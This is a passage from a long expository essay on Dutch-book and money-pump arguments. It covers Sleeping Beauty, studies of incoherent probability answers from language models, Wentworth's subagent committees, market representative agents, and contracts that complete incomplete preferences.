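Briggs replied in 2010 that a halfer loses only if she also follows causal decision theory. An agent who follows this theory judges an act by what it causes. The pill ensures that Monday's choice has no effect on Tuesday's, so a causal halfer values accepting the bet now at e more than refusing it, whatever she does at the other awakening. An agent who follows evidential decision theory instead judges an act by what she should expect if she performs it. Beauty has the same evidence at both awakenings and would presumably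 make the same choice, so if she accepts now and the coin landed tails, she probably accepts twice. An evidential halfer therefore values accepting at −5 + 1.5e and refuses.

The same reasoning gives the most each kind of agent will pay on waking for a bet that returns 1 if the coin landed heads.

| Price for heads on waking | Causal decision theory | Evidential decision theory |
|---|---|---|
| Credence of 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
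| Credence of 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/5 |

If Beauty also bets on the coin at even odds on Sunday, the only safe price for an awakening bet that pays 1 on heads is 1/3. If she buys this bet for x at every awakening, she gains 1 − x on heads and loses 2x on tails. At even odds, the gain and loss balance only when x is 1/3. Hitchcock's book exploits a price of 1/2. Briggs's book against evidential thirders exploits a price of 1/5. Its Sunday bet pays 15 + 2e on heads and −15 + e on tails, and each awakening bet pays −20 + e on heads and 5 + e on tails. The total is again −5 + 3e on both heads and tails.

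A causal thirder and an evidential halfer both quote the safe price, so the Dutch books don't determine what Beauty should believe. Similarly, the agent for whom money was worth twice as much in rain priced a bet on rain at 2/3, although its credence was 1/2. In Beauty's case, each bet counts twice if the coin landed tails.

Zhang defends the credence of 1/2 by arguing that causal decision theory doesn't suit the problem. People usually apply it when the factors they can't influence lie in the past, whereas on Monday Beauty's Tuesday choice is still to come. This objection is weak because causal decision theory depends on what an act can influence, not on when things happen. Zhang also thinks that a causal halfer who foresees the loss should refuse to join the experiment or ask to stop it on Monday. Either step would save her money, but Alan could also have saved his by not betting on whales,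 and his prices would still have been incoherent.

Zhang's remaining objection uses a case with a hundred awakenings after tails. A causal halfer would then lose far more, which Zhang thinks should make the halfer less confident in her decision theory. But she could just as well doubt her credence, since the counterpart of a causal thirder in this case has a credence of 1/101 in heads, and the Dutch book fails against her.

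Zhang also gives a separate reply to Elga, which builds on a point by Marc Burock. If the experimenter tosses the coin on Monday night, learning that it is Monday also tells Beauty that the coin is still untossed, which she can't learn in the original story. Zhang keeps the toss on Sunday and calculates that Beauty's credence in heads should be 2/3 when she learns it is Monday. But the calculation assumes that "heads, and it is Monday" has a probability of 1/2, which thirders deny.

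### Conflicting opinions and lost information

Alan's prices for the two claims about whales conflict, and he could see this from a list of his bets. He would still have to change at least one of the prices to remove the conflict. A causal halfer's opinions about the coin don't conflict in this way, because her credence in heads is 1/2 both on Sunday and when she wakes up.

Suppose Beauty keeps a notebook of her bets. On Monday she finds only the Sunday bet in it, and accepts another because, as far as she knows, heads is at least as likely as tails. If she wakes on Tuesday, she finds two bets, realises that the coin must have landed tails, and refuses a third. She now loses 5 − 3e on heads but gains 5 + 2e on tails, so she avoids the sure loss because she can work out from the notebook what day it is.

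Alan's Dutch book shows that his opinions can't all be right, whatever he remembers. Hitchcock's book, used against a causal halfer, exploits information that the pill made her forget. This gives her a good reason to make a plan on Sunday or keep a notebook, but it is poor evidence that she has assigned the wrong probability to heads.

### Asking a language model one question at a time

Language models raise the same problem in practice. A language model is a neural network that repeatedly predicts the next word from the text so far. Its weights, the numbers set by training, are the same in every conversation. But unless somebody adds a memory, the text of one conversation contains nothing from any other, so a model that prices a bet in one conversation has no access to the prices it gave in others.

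Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested fifteen models on share prices. They chose 100 combinations of a share and a date, and showed each model the share's previous sixty daily returns without naming the company. They divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges and asked for the probability of each of the fourteen events that can be built from them, excluding the impossible and certain events. They asked each question in a separate session. Including the variations described below, the study collected 365,100 answers.

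Andrews and Sarkar treated the answers as prices and calculated the largest profit that a bookmaker could guarantee if his stakes, whether he buys or sells, total at most 1. Without this limit, he could multiply any profit by raising the stakes. The largest guaranteed profit is also the smallest d for which changing each price by at most d can make the prices coherent. For Alan's prices of 0.60 and 0.50, it is 0.05, since 0.55 and 0.45 would be coherent.

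In one example from the study, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges and 0.8167 to the two combined. A bookmaker who buys a third of a unit of the bet on each range and sells a third of a unit of the bet on the combined range makes 0.0111 whatever happens to the share.

The average guaranteed profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Rounding can't explain even the lower figure, because rounding answers to four decimal places can create a profit of at most 0.00005. Coherence varied about a hundredfold between models, much more than accuracy did, although the more coherent models also tended to be more accurate.

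The other experiments on GPT-OSS-120B help explain the source of the conflicts. When Andrews and Sarkar repeated the questions, 95 per cent of the answers were identical across all five rounds, so random variation was not the main cause. Irrelevant remarks, such as one that the user's phone battery was at 70 per cent, made the prices less coherent, in some cases by a factor of ten. When a single query contained all fourteen questions, the guaranteed profit fell almost to zero.

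*From Prompts to Posteriors* directly compares separate conversations with a single one. It uses thirty sets of questions about future events: ten pair a claim with its negation, ten cover a series of thresholds, and ten phrase the same question in two ways. In separate conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a probability of 0.50 that a Democrat would win the 2028 presidential election and 0.55 that someone else would. It also gave a probability of 0.80 that Nvidia's shares would close below $150 on some day in 2026, and 0.90 that they would close below $140 on some day that year.

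When the questions were asked in separate conversations, more than half of the sets produced a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and question type. When each conversation kept the earlier questions and answers, the rate fell to 10 per cent for Gemini and to one set in thirty for Gemma 4, a smaller model with public weights. These figures count any mismatch, however small, and the models' answers varied somewhat at random, so the figures are a poor guide to how much a bookmaker could win. One pair of wordings also isn't equivalent, because a court can block a rule without striking it down.

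*From Prompts to Posteriors* attributes the conflicts to the lack of a lasting representation shared across conversations, not to an inability to apply the rules of probability. This fits the results, but coherent answers within one conversation are weak evidence of settled opinions, because a model with its earlier answer of 0.50 in context only has to subtract from 1 to get a matching probability for the negation.

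These cases resemble Alan's more than Beauty's. Every session about a share contained the same sixty returns, so all of them had the same information about the share. The sessions lacked each other's answers, but a forecaster with consistent opinions doesn't need those. Four probabilities written on a card, one for each range, would be enough to answer all fourteen questions coherently, in any order and with no memory of earlier answers.

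### Does the model count as one agent?

Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that these conflicts follow from how language models produce text. Suppose A and B are incompatible, and a model's probabilities for its possible answers reflect three forecasts.

| | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Forecast 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
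| Forecast 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Most probable answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

A person who was unsure which forecast was right could give the weighted averages, which are coherent. A model that always gives its most probable answer will give 30% for "A or B", because two of the forecasts give that number. If each bet pays $100, the model buys the bets on A and B for $70 in total and sells the bet on "A or B" for $30, so it loses $40 whatever happens. A model that picks answers at random, in proportion to their probabilities, can give different answers even to the same question asked twice.

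Goldstein's argument assumes that the model's probabilities for answers to related questions are consistent with each other, and that the model is uncertain which number to give. He defends the second assumption by pointing out that training rewards models for spreading probability over many continuations. But GPT-OSS-120B, with random sampling switched on, nearly always gave the same number when Andrews and Sarkar repeated a question. Its answers were still incoherent, so Goldstein's mechanism can't be the main explanation in that case. He also doesn't show that incoherence is inevitable, since a model could learn to put nearly all its probability on the weighted average.

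Goldstein then distinguishes the agent of the model, which would have to be committed to the answers in every conversation, from the agent of the context, which exists within one conversation. Once a conversation contains prices of 30% for A and 40% for B, a capable model can work out that the price of "A or B" must be 70% if A and B are mutually exclusive. Goldstein compares this to a person whose betting dispositions are incoherent but who bets coherently whenever they remember their earlier bets. He concludes that the results are a serious problem for treating the underlying model as an agent, but may still allow us to treat a single conversation as one.

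A model's answers within a single context are coherent partly by accident. In Goldstein's example, if the first question is about "A or B", the model answers 30% and then has to give A and B probabilities consistent with that answer. If the questions about A and B come first, "A or B" ends up at 70%. The answers are coherent within each conversation, but a bookmaker can buy the bet on "A or B" for $30 in the first and sell it for $70 in the second.

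Other researchers expect all the prices given by one set of weights to be consistent with one another. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, point out that every question is about the same world, so a model's confidence in all its answers should fit a single probability distribution. They tested a Qwen model on two-step questions, such as where the author of a certain novel was born, and measured its confidence by the share of sixteen attempts that agreed. For 31 per cent of the questions, the model was more confident in its answer to the whole question than in its answer to the second step alone, with the author's name supplied. Anyone who gets the whole question right also gets the second step right, so confidence should never be higher for the whole question. They allow that the measurement may be at fault, because the share of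 attempts that agree may not reflect what the model believes.

Some developers reject this standard. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, describes a commercial model that, according to its documentation, gave a question and its negation probabilities that added up to 1.19. The developer advised users not to expect the model's answers to separate questions to obey such arithmetic, but also called the model calibrated, meaning that events it gives a probability of 0.70 happen about 70 per cent of the time. Kato shows that the two statements are compatible. Suppose an event happens half the time, and a model always gives it the correct probability of 1 or 0 but always gives its negation 1/2. The answers to each question are perfectly calibrated, but the two probabilities add up to 1.5 or 0.5, so a bookmaker can make 0.50 every time.

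This hypothetical model is like a couple in which one partner knows the answer and the other doesn't. Whether its conflicting prices are irrational or just a disagreement depends on whether it counts as one agent. A Dutch book can't show that it does, because the argument assumes that one agent holds all the bets. Goldstein's conclusion therefore also depends on his claim, which many philosophers accept, that something must behave mostly coherently to have beliefs and desires.

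A company that lets a model trade in thousands of conversations on a single account has a simpler reason to care, because it pays for every mismatch whether or not the model is an agent. Coherent prices would not protect it completely. Suppose the company makes Beauty's Sunday bet, and a customer then opens one conversation if the coin lands heads and two if it lands tails, offering the awakening bet in each. A model that always prices heads at 1/2, regardless of the number of conversations, will lose the company the same 5 − 3e that Beauty lost. A shared record of open bets could prevent that loss, as Beauty's notebook did. With the share prices, a record would only reveal the conflict, and the model would still have to change at least one price.

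## What if the agent's choices depend on an internal state that nobody can bet on?

When Sleeping Beauty keeps a notebook of her bets, she refuses on Tuesday a bet she accepted on Monday. Her record of past bets is an internal state, meaning a variable inside the agent that affects its choices but is not among the outcomes anyone offers it. The basic Dutch-book theorem does not include such a variable, because it describes an agent by a single list of prices. The money-pump argument does not include one either, which matters because the argument is a common reason for thinking that a rational agent must have a utility function. A utility function gives every option a score so that the agent always prefers the higher-scoring one.

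### What a money pump takes for granted

Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, a popular defence of expected utility, begins with the money-pump argument against circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. If an agent can compare any two of finitely many options, and its preferences contain no cycles, even ones where some steps are ties, we can rank the options from worst to best and use their places in the ranking as utilities.

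The pump works only if holding C and then B leaves the agent's preferences unchanged. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) calls this assumption Markov preference, meaning that an agent's preferences from now on do not depend on its history. If holding C changed the agent's mind about A, the agent might keep B, and the cycle would stop.

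Preferences that depend on the agent's current position can also create a cycle. *Understanding Selection Theorems* gives the example of a cleaning robot that thinks a floor would be cleaner with polish but, once it has applied the polish, thinks the floor would be cleaner without it, so it keeps putting polish on and taking it off. An agent that instead prefers whatever it already has doesn't get stuck in this cycle.

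### The agent that keeps its topping

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth describes an agent that prefers any topping to plain cheese pizza, and prefers pepperoni and mushrooms together to either alone. It won't exchange a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one.

This agent has no preference between the two toppings, but it isn't indifferent. An indifferent agent would swap back and forth for free, and would swap if offered a cent to do so. Suppose the pizza agent refuses to swap either pizza for the other plus a cent. Then no utility function fits its choices. If the two pizzas had equal utility, mushroom plus a cent would have more utility than pepperoni, and the agent would take it.

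Wentworth draws such preferences as a graph, with an arrow from each option to any option the agent would trade it for. Arrows lead from cheese to pepperoni and to mushroom, and from each of those to the pizza with both toppings. The graph has no cycle of arrows, which a money pump would require.

Without cycles, we can line up the options so that every arrow points forward. Two line-ups work here, one with pepperoni before mushroom and one with pepperoni after it. Either gives a score that matches every preference the agent has, but also adds a preference between pepperoni and mushroom that the agent lacks. We can avoid this by giving one line-up to each member of a committee that changes its pizza only if both members approve.

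| Score | Cheese | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Second member | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The first member vetoes any exchange of mushroom for pepperoni, and the second vetoes the reverse. They agree on every other improvement, so the committee makes the same choices as the agent.

The same method works for any finite set of options. If no path of arrows connects two options in either direction, we can add an arrow either way without creating a cycle, so some line-ups put the first option ahead of the second and others put it behind. A committee with one member for every possible line-up is therefore unanimous exactly where the agent has a preference.

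Usually a much smaller committee is enough. Mathematicians call the smallest number of members that works the order dimension of the graph, because each member's scores can serve as one coordinate of a point in space. The pizza agent needs two members, and so does an agent that keeps whichever of a hundred toppings it has, since the second member can rank the toppings in the reverse of the first member's order. But an agent that wants pepperoni, mushrooms and anchovies, and never trades a topping it has for any others, needs three. With infinitely many options, the committee may need infinitely many members.

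Wentworth suggests that people's choices may come from competing parts that negotiate. The theorem is weak evidence for this, because it shows that any agent without cyclic preferences can be described as a committee, regardless of how the agent works inside.

### Splitting one city into two

The committee can also represent path-dependent preferences, where an agent's preference between the same two outcomes depends on how it reached its present position. In Wentworth's example, a traveller prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but has the opposite preference after coming from Philadelphia. Someone who didn't record the route would see the traveller prefer each city to the other, and might expect to make money from the traveller.

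We remove the path dependence by splitting each city into full states, such as "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia". An arrow leads from Boston to New York for someone who came from Washington, and from New York to Boston for someone who came from Philadelphia. These arrows connect different pairs of full states, so there is no cycle.

There is also no arrow between the two New Yorks, because the traveller cannot change where the trip began. The traveller has no preference between the two, just as the pizza agent has none between its two toppings, so a unanimous committee can represent the traveller's choices too.

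The claim that an agent has no cycles means something only if we limit what a state may include. If a full state includes the whole history, no state ever occurs twice, and even the victim of a money pump has no cycle. The victim ends in the state "A, after three trades", which differs from the state it started in.

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* limits what the agent can value to the final state. Suppose an agent can move from any state to any other at each step, but always stays where it is. Whichever state it starts in, it passes up all the others, so its behaviour is optimal only if all final states are equally valuable. If the agent could also value what happens along the way, any behaviour would be optimal for some set of values.

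### Markets with the same prices and different owners

Wentworth's main example of an internal state is the distribution of wealth among the traders in a market. He regards financial markets as a prime example of a system that nobody can exploit, but argues that a market need not have a utility function.

Suppose two traders, Alice and Bob, own all the peppers and mushrooms in a market. Alice's utility from p peppers and m mushrooms is log p + ½ log m, so she prefers the bundle with the larger p²m. Bob's utility is ½ log p + log m, so he prefers the bundle with the larger pm².

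The price is three peppers for a mushroom. Alice is content at this price when she has six times as many peppers as mushrooms. For instance, with 600 peppers and 100 mushrooms, she values 1 per cent more peppers as much as 2 per cent more mushrooms. She therefore values six peppers as much as two mushrooms, which matches the price. By the same reasoning, Bob is content when he has one and a half times as many peppers as mushrooms.

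Now an outsider offers 60,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms. Two markets with the same price give different answers.

| | Alice owns nearly everything | Bob owns nearly everything |
|---|---|---|
| Main owner's peppers, before and after | 120,000 and 180,000 | 30,000 and 90,000 |
| Main owner's mushrooms, before and after | 20,000 and 10,000 | 20,000 and 10,000 |
| Change in p²m (Alice) or pm² (Bob) | × 1.125 | × 0.75 |
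| Answer | Accept | Refuse |

The other trader has only one or two mushrooms and a few peppers, which is not enough to compensate Bob for his loss. An outsider who knew only the price could not predict the answer.

These markets also differ in their total stock of peppers, so an outsider who counted the stock could tell them apart. But ownership matters even when the stock stays the same. Alice spends two thirds of her wealth on peppers and Bob spends one third of his. If Alice owns a fraction w of their combined wealth, they spend (1 + w)/3 of it on peppers.

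Suppose the market holds 100 peppers and 100 mushrooms, and Alice and Bob have equal wealth, so one pepper trades for one mushroom. Alice and Bob then bet on a coin toss, and the winner ends up with 80 per cent of the wealth. If Alice wins, a mushroom costs two thirds of a pepper, and the market will sell an outsider a mushroom for a pepper. If Bob wins, a mushroom costs one and a half peppers, and the market will give an outsider a pepper for a mushroom. The market holds the same stock in both cases, but its preference depends on its history, as the traveller's does.

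An outsider could profit by buying mushrooms while Alice was rich and selling them back once Bob was rich. But he can't make Alice hand her wealth to Bob. In the graph of full states, no arrow leads from one distribution of wealth to the other, because the trader who would become poorer vetoes the move.

### What economists mean by a representative agent

Economists describe this problem as the absence of a representative agent, a single imaginary person whose choices match those of a whole economy. Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, trace the modern theory to William Gorman. In 1953 he concluded that for total demand to depend only on total income, and not on how people divide it, everyone must spend an extra unit of income on the same goods in the same proportions. Alice and Bob don't meet this condition, because Alice would spend more of an extra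 coin on peppers than Bob would.

Jackson and Yariv use a stricter definition of a representative agent. They require the utility of the average allocation to equal the weighted average of people's utilities, however the goods are divided, and they prove that only utilities linear in the goods satisfy this. Two people with the same logarithmic utility for money don't meet this requirement. If one has 150 and the other 50, their average utility is the logarithm of 86.6, but the utility of their average wealth is the logarithm of 100. The two people would still pass Gorman's test, so the lack of a representative agent in the stricter sense doesn't show that a market has path-dependent preferences.

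Maliar and Maliar (2005) study a social utility function derived from an imaginary planner's problem. They can sometimes construct it even when Gorman's representative consumer doesn't exist, but it then depends on what they call "heterogeneity" parameters. For Alice and Bob, w is such a parameter. When w is fixed, the market ranks total stocks as one person would, by (1 + w)/3 times the logarithm of peppers plus (2 − w)/3 times the logarithm of mushrooms. Wentworth is therefore right that the market has no single utility function over its total stock, but the reason is that w can change.

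### Traders who maximise log wealth

In some markets a change in the distribution of wealth is harmless. The two traders who disagreed about rain, with credences of 0.80 and 0.40, each had 100 and valued extra money in inverse proportion to their wealth. They therefore maximised the expected logarithm of their wealth, a strategy gamblers call Kelly betting, which maximises the long-run growth rate of their money. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, prove that when all traders bet this way, the price is the average of their credences, weighted by wealth. When traders have equal wealth, the price is the unweighted average, a known result that *Condorcet Markets* (2023) also uses, so the price here is 0.60.

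At that price, the first trader stakes half of her wealth on rain and the second stakes a third of his on dry weather. Her 50 buys 83.33 bets on rain at 0.60 each, and his 33.33 buys 83.33 bets on dry weather at 0.40 each, so the two sides match. If it rains, she has 133.33 and he has 66.67.

Suppose both traders have the same credences in rain for every day and think the days independent.

| | Before | After rain | After a dry day |
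|---|---|---|---|
| First trader's share of wealth | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/4 |
| Second trader's share of wealth | 1/2 | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| Price of rain on the next day | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

A statistician who thought the two forecasts equally likely to be right would get the same numbers. After rain, Bayes' rule gives the first forecast a probability of 0.5 × 0.80/0.60, or 2/3. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this always happens, because each trader's wealth is multiplied by their credence in the outcome that occurred, divided by that outcome's price. The market price therefore changes as if one person were learning, although neither trader's credences change.

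A bookmaker also cannot exploit the change, because the average of the two later prices, weighted by the market's own probabilities, equals the present price: 0.6 × 0.667 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.60. This is the averaging condition that protects an agent from Dutch books spread over time.

The order of the evidence doesn't matter either. The first trader has 40 per cent of the wealth after one rainy day and one dry day, whichever comes first. In a simulation by Beygelzimer and colleagues, a hundred traders with random beliefs bet on a repeated event that happened in ten of the first fifteen rounds. The distribution of their wealth then closely matched the one that Bayes' rule gives for those results, starting from Laplace's uniform prior.

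This depends on how much the traders bet. If our two traders stake only half as much, the first has 45.1 per cent of the wealth after a rainy day and then a dry one, but 46.0 per cent after a dry day and then a rainy one. The averaging condition still holds, so there is no Dutch book. But the wealth shares now depend on the order of the days, even though both traders think the order is irrelevant. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated traders who staked a fifth of the full amount, and found that recent rounds affected the price more than older ones.

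Traders can have a representative agent even if their utility is not logarithmic. In *Belief aggregation for representative agent models*, Zimper (2022) derives the representative agent's beliefs when markets are complete and traders have different beliefs but the same attitude to risk.

### Which internal states matter?

Every Bayesian agent has an internal state, because it remembers its evidence. When the barometer fell, the agent's price for a bet on rain rose from 0.50 to 0.80. But before the barometer fell, the agent's price was already 0.80 for a bet on rain that would be called off if the barometer didn't fall. An internal state that only records evidence causes no trouble for the Dutch-book theorem, because the agent's earlier prices determine its later ones. Among traders who maximise log wealth, their shares of the total wealth are an internal state of this kind.

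Alice's and Bob's shares record evidence, but they also affect the market's preferences. The coin toss that makes Alice rich provides no information about peppers or mushrooms, yet it changes which one the market will trade for the other. When an internal state alters preferences between the same goods, the description of the options has to include that state. Otherwise, the agent may appear to have cyclic preferences when it doesn't.

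The same variable can reflect evidence on one occasion and not on another. Suppose that the first trader unexpectedly inherits 100 instead of winning a bet on rain. She again has two thirds of the wealth, and the price of rain rises from 0.60 to 0.67, as it did after a rainy day, but nobody has learned anything about the weather. A bookmaker who knew about the inheritance in advance could buy a bet on rain for 0.60 and sell it back for 0.67. The two traders together would lose 0.07 whatever the weather, although each made only trades that looked good to them. In this respect they resemble the husband and wife whose separate prices allowed a sure profit. If the first trader had also known about the inheritance, she could have borrowed against it, and the price would have risen at once.

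Some agents need an internal state to carry out their own plans. Pitis describes someone who can work or play each day. A day of play is worth 0.5 and a day of work 0.3, but the value of play halves with each day of delay, while the value of work falls by only a tenth. Three plans have these values:

| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
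| Play today and tomorrow, then always work | 3.18 |

The person therefore plays today and intends to work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the calculation is the same, so they play again and end up playing every day, which is worth only 1.00. Pitis proves that this problem is general. If objectives may have different discount rates, no way of combining them can simultaneously meet the standard axioms for expected utility, keep today's plans acceptable tomorrow, rank two options equally whenever every objective does, and not depend on history.

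The remedy is to add one parameter for each objective to the state. The person can carry forward the weights that today's plan gives to tomorrow, 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. With those weights, working from tomorrow onward is worth 2.70 and playing for one more day first is worth 2.68, so the person keeps to the plan. Like Alice's share of the wealth, the weights determine how much each competing interest counts, and they contain no evidence about the world.

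### With and without uncertainty

Wentworth's argument covers the deterministic case, in which each choice has a certain outcome. In this case, any preferences without cycles over a finite set of full states match those of a committee of utility maximisers that decides unanimously. He conjectures that, under uncertainty, a committee of Bayesian utility maximisers can represent any path-dependent system that nobody can exploit, and calls this a wide-open problem. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he withdrew his claim that incomplete preferences need not leave an agent worse off, because the committee's members could gain by signing contracts with each other.

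Exploitation is harder to define under uncertainty. After the inheritance, the bookmaker was guaranteed a profit from the two traders together, yet each trader expected to gain. A single agent with both opinions would have been certain to lose money, but a committee that judges each trade by its members' expectations would have approved the trades.

A standard tool for combining preferences also can't be used when people disagree about probabilities. John Harsanyi proved that if a group and all its members maximise expected utility, and the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Pitis points out that this theorem assumes everyone uses the same probabilities.

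Part of the answer is already known for agents without path dependence. Suppose our two weather forecasters pool their money and bet only when both approve. They will buy a bet on rain for up to 0.40 and sell one for 0.80 or more, so together they are an agent with separate buying and selling prices. Nobody can guarantee them a loss, because every probability from 0.40 to 0.80 fits those prices. The set of expected utilities in Nau's theorem on incomplete preferences works like a unanimous committee whose members have their own utilities as well as their own probabilities. But it describes the agent's preferences at one time and doesn't cover an internal state that changes them.

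*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* also leaves out uncertainty. Its proof works backwards from the values of the final states to find the best value reachable from each earlier state. This method fails if the agent can't tell which state it is in. The agent could then do better by storing information for later, so a full theorem would have to account for memory. It would also have to derive the agent's probabilities along with its values.

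*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) starts from the committee's members, each with a probability distribution over outcomes and a measure of its own welfare. It combines their distributions by raising each agent's probabilities to the power of that agent's weight, multiplying them, and rescaling the results to sum to 1. With equal weights, credences of 0.80 and 0.40 in rain become 0.62. The paper proves that, for any group size of two or more, there are beliefs, welfare measures and weights that give every member higher expected welfare under the combined distribution than under its own. Every member of such a group benefits from acting as one agent. Wentworth's conjecture needs a proof in the opposite direction, from a system that nobody can exploit to a committee that makes the same choices.

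## Does an agent with incomplete preferences gain by completing them?

Wentworth originally saw nothing wrong with a committee whose members veto each other's trades, as long as nobody could exploit it. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares objected that members who value what they own would find a way around their own vetoes. Suppose the market in peppers and mushrooms gets two offers. The first would take a pepper from Alice and give Bob two mushrooms. The second would give Alice three peppers and take two mushrooms from Bob. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second. If they accepted both, Alice would be two peppers ahead and Bob would have what he started with, so Alice could hand him one of her peppers and both would gain. Wentworth came to agree, and he and David Lorell set out a general version of the argument in *Why Not Subagents?*

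### Two people and one pizza

In their example, John and David share a pizza, starting with plain cheese. Three times, someone offers to replace the pizza they have with a randomly chosen one, and they accept only if both prefer the new one.

| Utility | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But if they have mushroom, John vetoes anchovy, and if they have anchovy, David vetoes pepperoni.

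Wentworth and Lorell call an agent's preferences strongly incomplete if, for some three options A, B and C, the agent prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them. Here A is mushroom, B is pepperoni and C is anchovy. No utility function fits such preferences. If having no preference means equal utility, anchovy has the same utility as both mushroom and pepperoni. Mushroom and pepperoni must then have equal utility, which contradicts the pair's preference for pepperoni.

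Incomplete preferences without such a triple fit a utility function. For the agent that kept whichever topping it had, scores of 0 for cheese, 1 for either topping and 2 for both fit its choices until an offer of mushroom plus a cent created such a triple. In general, without such a triple, an agent that has no preference between A and B or between B and C also has none between A and C. We can therefore group the options that the agent has no preference between, rank the groups and use the ranks as utilities.

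### A contract with a random draw

Suppose that, over many games, John and David get 40 chances to swap mushroom for anchovy and 60 to swap anchovy for pepperoni. John could promise not to veto the first kind of swap if David promised not to veto the second. But they would then have 20 fewer anchovy pizzas than without the deal, and David might like anchovy too much to agree.

Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising. The pair allow all of the first swaps and two thirds of the second. Forty pizzas change from mushroom to anchovy and forty from anchovy to pepperoni, so anchovy is as common as before. On net, forty mushroom pizzas have become pepperoni, which both prefer.

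| Total change in utility | John | David, if anchovy is worth 3 to him | David, if anchovy is worth 6 to him |
|---|---|---|---|
| All swaps allowed | +80 | +20 | −40 |
| All of the first kind, two thirds of the second | +40 | +40 | +40 |

The same method works with other numbers. The pair can give up one veto for certain and adjust the probability of giving up the other until anchovy is as common as it was before. Wentworth and Lorell admit that extra swaps may change what the pair can trade for later. They present their argument as an intuitive sketch that someone else should make rigorous.

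The draw happens once, when the pair sign. John gives up his veto for certain, and David gives up his with probability 2/3. If David gives it up, the pair rank all five pizzas, with pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. If he keeps it, they have no preference between anchovy and pepperoni but rank both above mushroom. In either case, a utility function can represent their preferences.

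Before the contract, John and David's vetoes were a fixed internal state of the pair, like the distribution of wealth in a market. No outsider could offer a trade in them, and either man would have blocked a change that made him worse off. The contract lets the two trade vetoes with each other. John gives up one of his for a two-thirds chance that David gives up one of his own. Both expect to gain, so neither blocks the deal.

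### What the contract takes for granted

The members must be able to commit to the contract. If the draw lets David keep his veto, John has given up his own and gets nothing in return. Forty pizzas change from mushroom to anchovy, so John loses 40 and David gains 80, and John would then prefer to cancel the contract.

Wentworth and Lorell also concede that their members plan inconsistently. During trading, John and David think only about the next pizza, so they would never accept a mushroom pizza in the hope of trading it to a vegetarian for sausage. Yet when they sign the contract, they consider every future offer. This makes sense if something else, such as a designer, evolution or neural network training, sets the preferences beforehand. Members who planned ahead throughout would value a pizza partly for what they could exchange it for. That value changes as time runs out and they learn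 more, so their contract would have to specify a policy instead of a fixed ranking.

A third condition is that the members agree about which offers to expect. Suppose both expect 40 chances to go from mushroom to anchovy, but John expects 60 chances to go from anchovy to pepperoni and David expects 300. If John gives up his veto for certain, he expects to gain only if David gives up his with a probability above 1/3, while David expects to gain only if that probability is below 4/15. So no contract of this type suits them both, although they could bet with each other on the number of offers.

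For the agent to gain, the relevant offers must also be available. The traveller whose choice between New York and Boston depends on the route has strongly incomplete preferences over full states, because "New York, from Philadelphia" can't be ranked against either city reached from Washington. But no offer moves the traveller from one starting point to the other, so there would be nothing to exchange under a contract.

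A group that has completed its preferences in this way has a representative agent. Wentworth and Lorell therefore ask economists who deny that real markets have a representative agent why they aren't rich, since a third party could arrange the missing contracts for a fee. Given the conditions above, a possible answer is that such contracts may be hard to write and enforce.

### A money pump for completeness

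The philosopher Elliott Thornley denies that incomplete preferences must make an agent worse off. In 2023 he reviewed the theorems that AI safety researchers had cited to show that an agent without a utility function can be exploited, and concluded that none of them shows this. Most of them assume complete preferences or numerical losses, and the Dutch-book theorem restricts only credences. Thornley is right about the theorems, but people also defend completeness with a money-pump argument, which Ruth Chang suggested in 1997 and Johan Gustafsson took up in a 2022 book.

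Suppose a single agent has the preferences that John and David have jointly, and may choose either option when it has no preference. It starts with a pepperoni pizza, trades it for anchovy, and then trades the anchovy for mushroom. It ends up with mushroom when it could have kept pepperoni, and this can happen even if it knew about both offers in advance.

Thornley replies that the agent's preferences allow these swaps but don't require them. The agent can follow a rule never to choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. After swapping pepperoni for anchovy, it then refuses to swap the anchovy for mushroom. In comments under the username EJT, Thornley calls this the Caprice Rule.

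He also argues that the rule never forces the agent to act against a preference. Suppose the agent has turned down A, so the rule forbids B, which it likes less than A, and leaves only C, which it likes less than B. The agent then likes C less than A too, and would have kept A if it had foreseen this choice. The argument assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive, that it knows what offers it will get and that it can reason backwards from the last one.

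Gustafsson defends the money pump with the principle that the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach. On this principle, an agent that has an anchovy pizza and is offered a mushroom one faces the same choice whether or not it once had pepperoni. Elga used similar reasoning about the second of his two bets on rain. The principle rules out the Caprice Rule, because that rule makes the trades an agent accepts depend on an internal state, its record of the options it has rejected.

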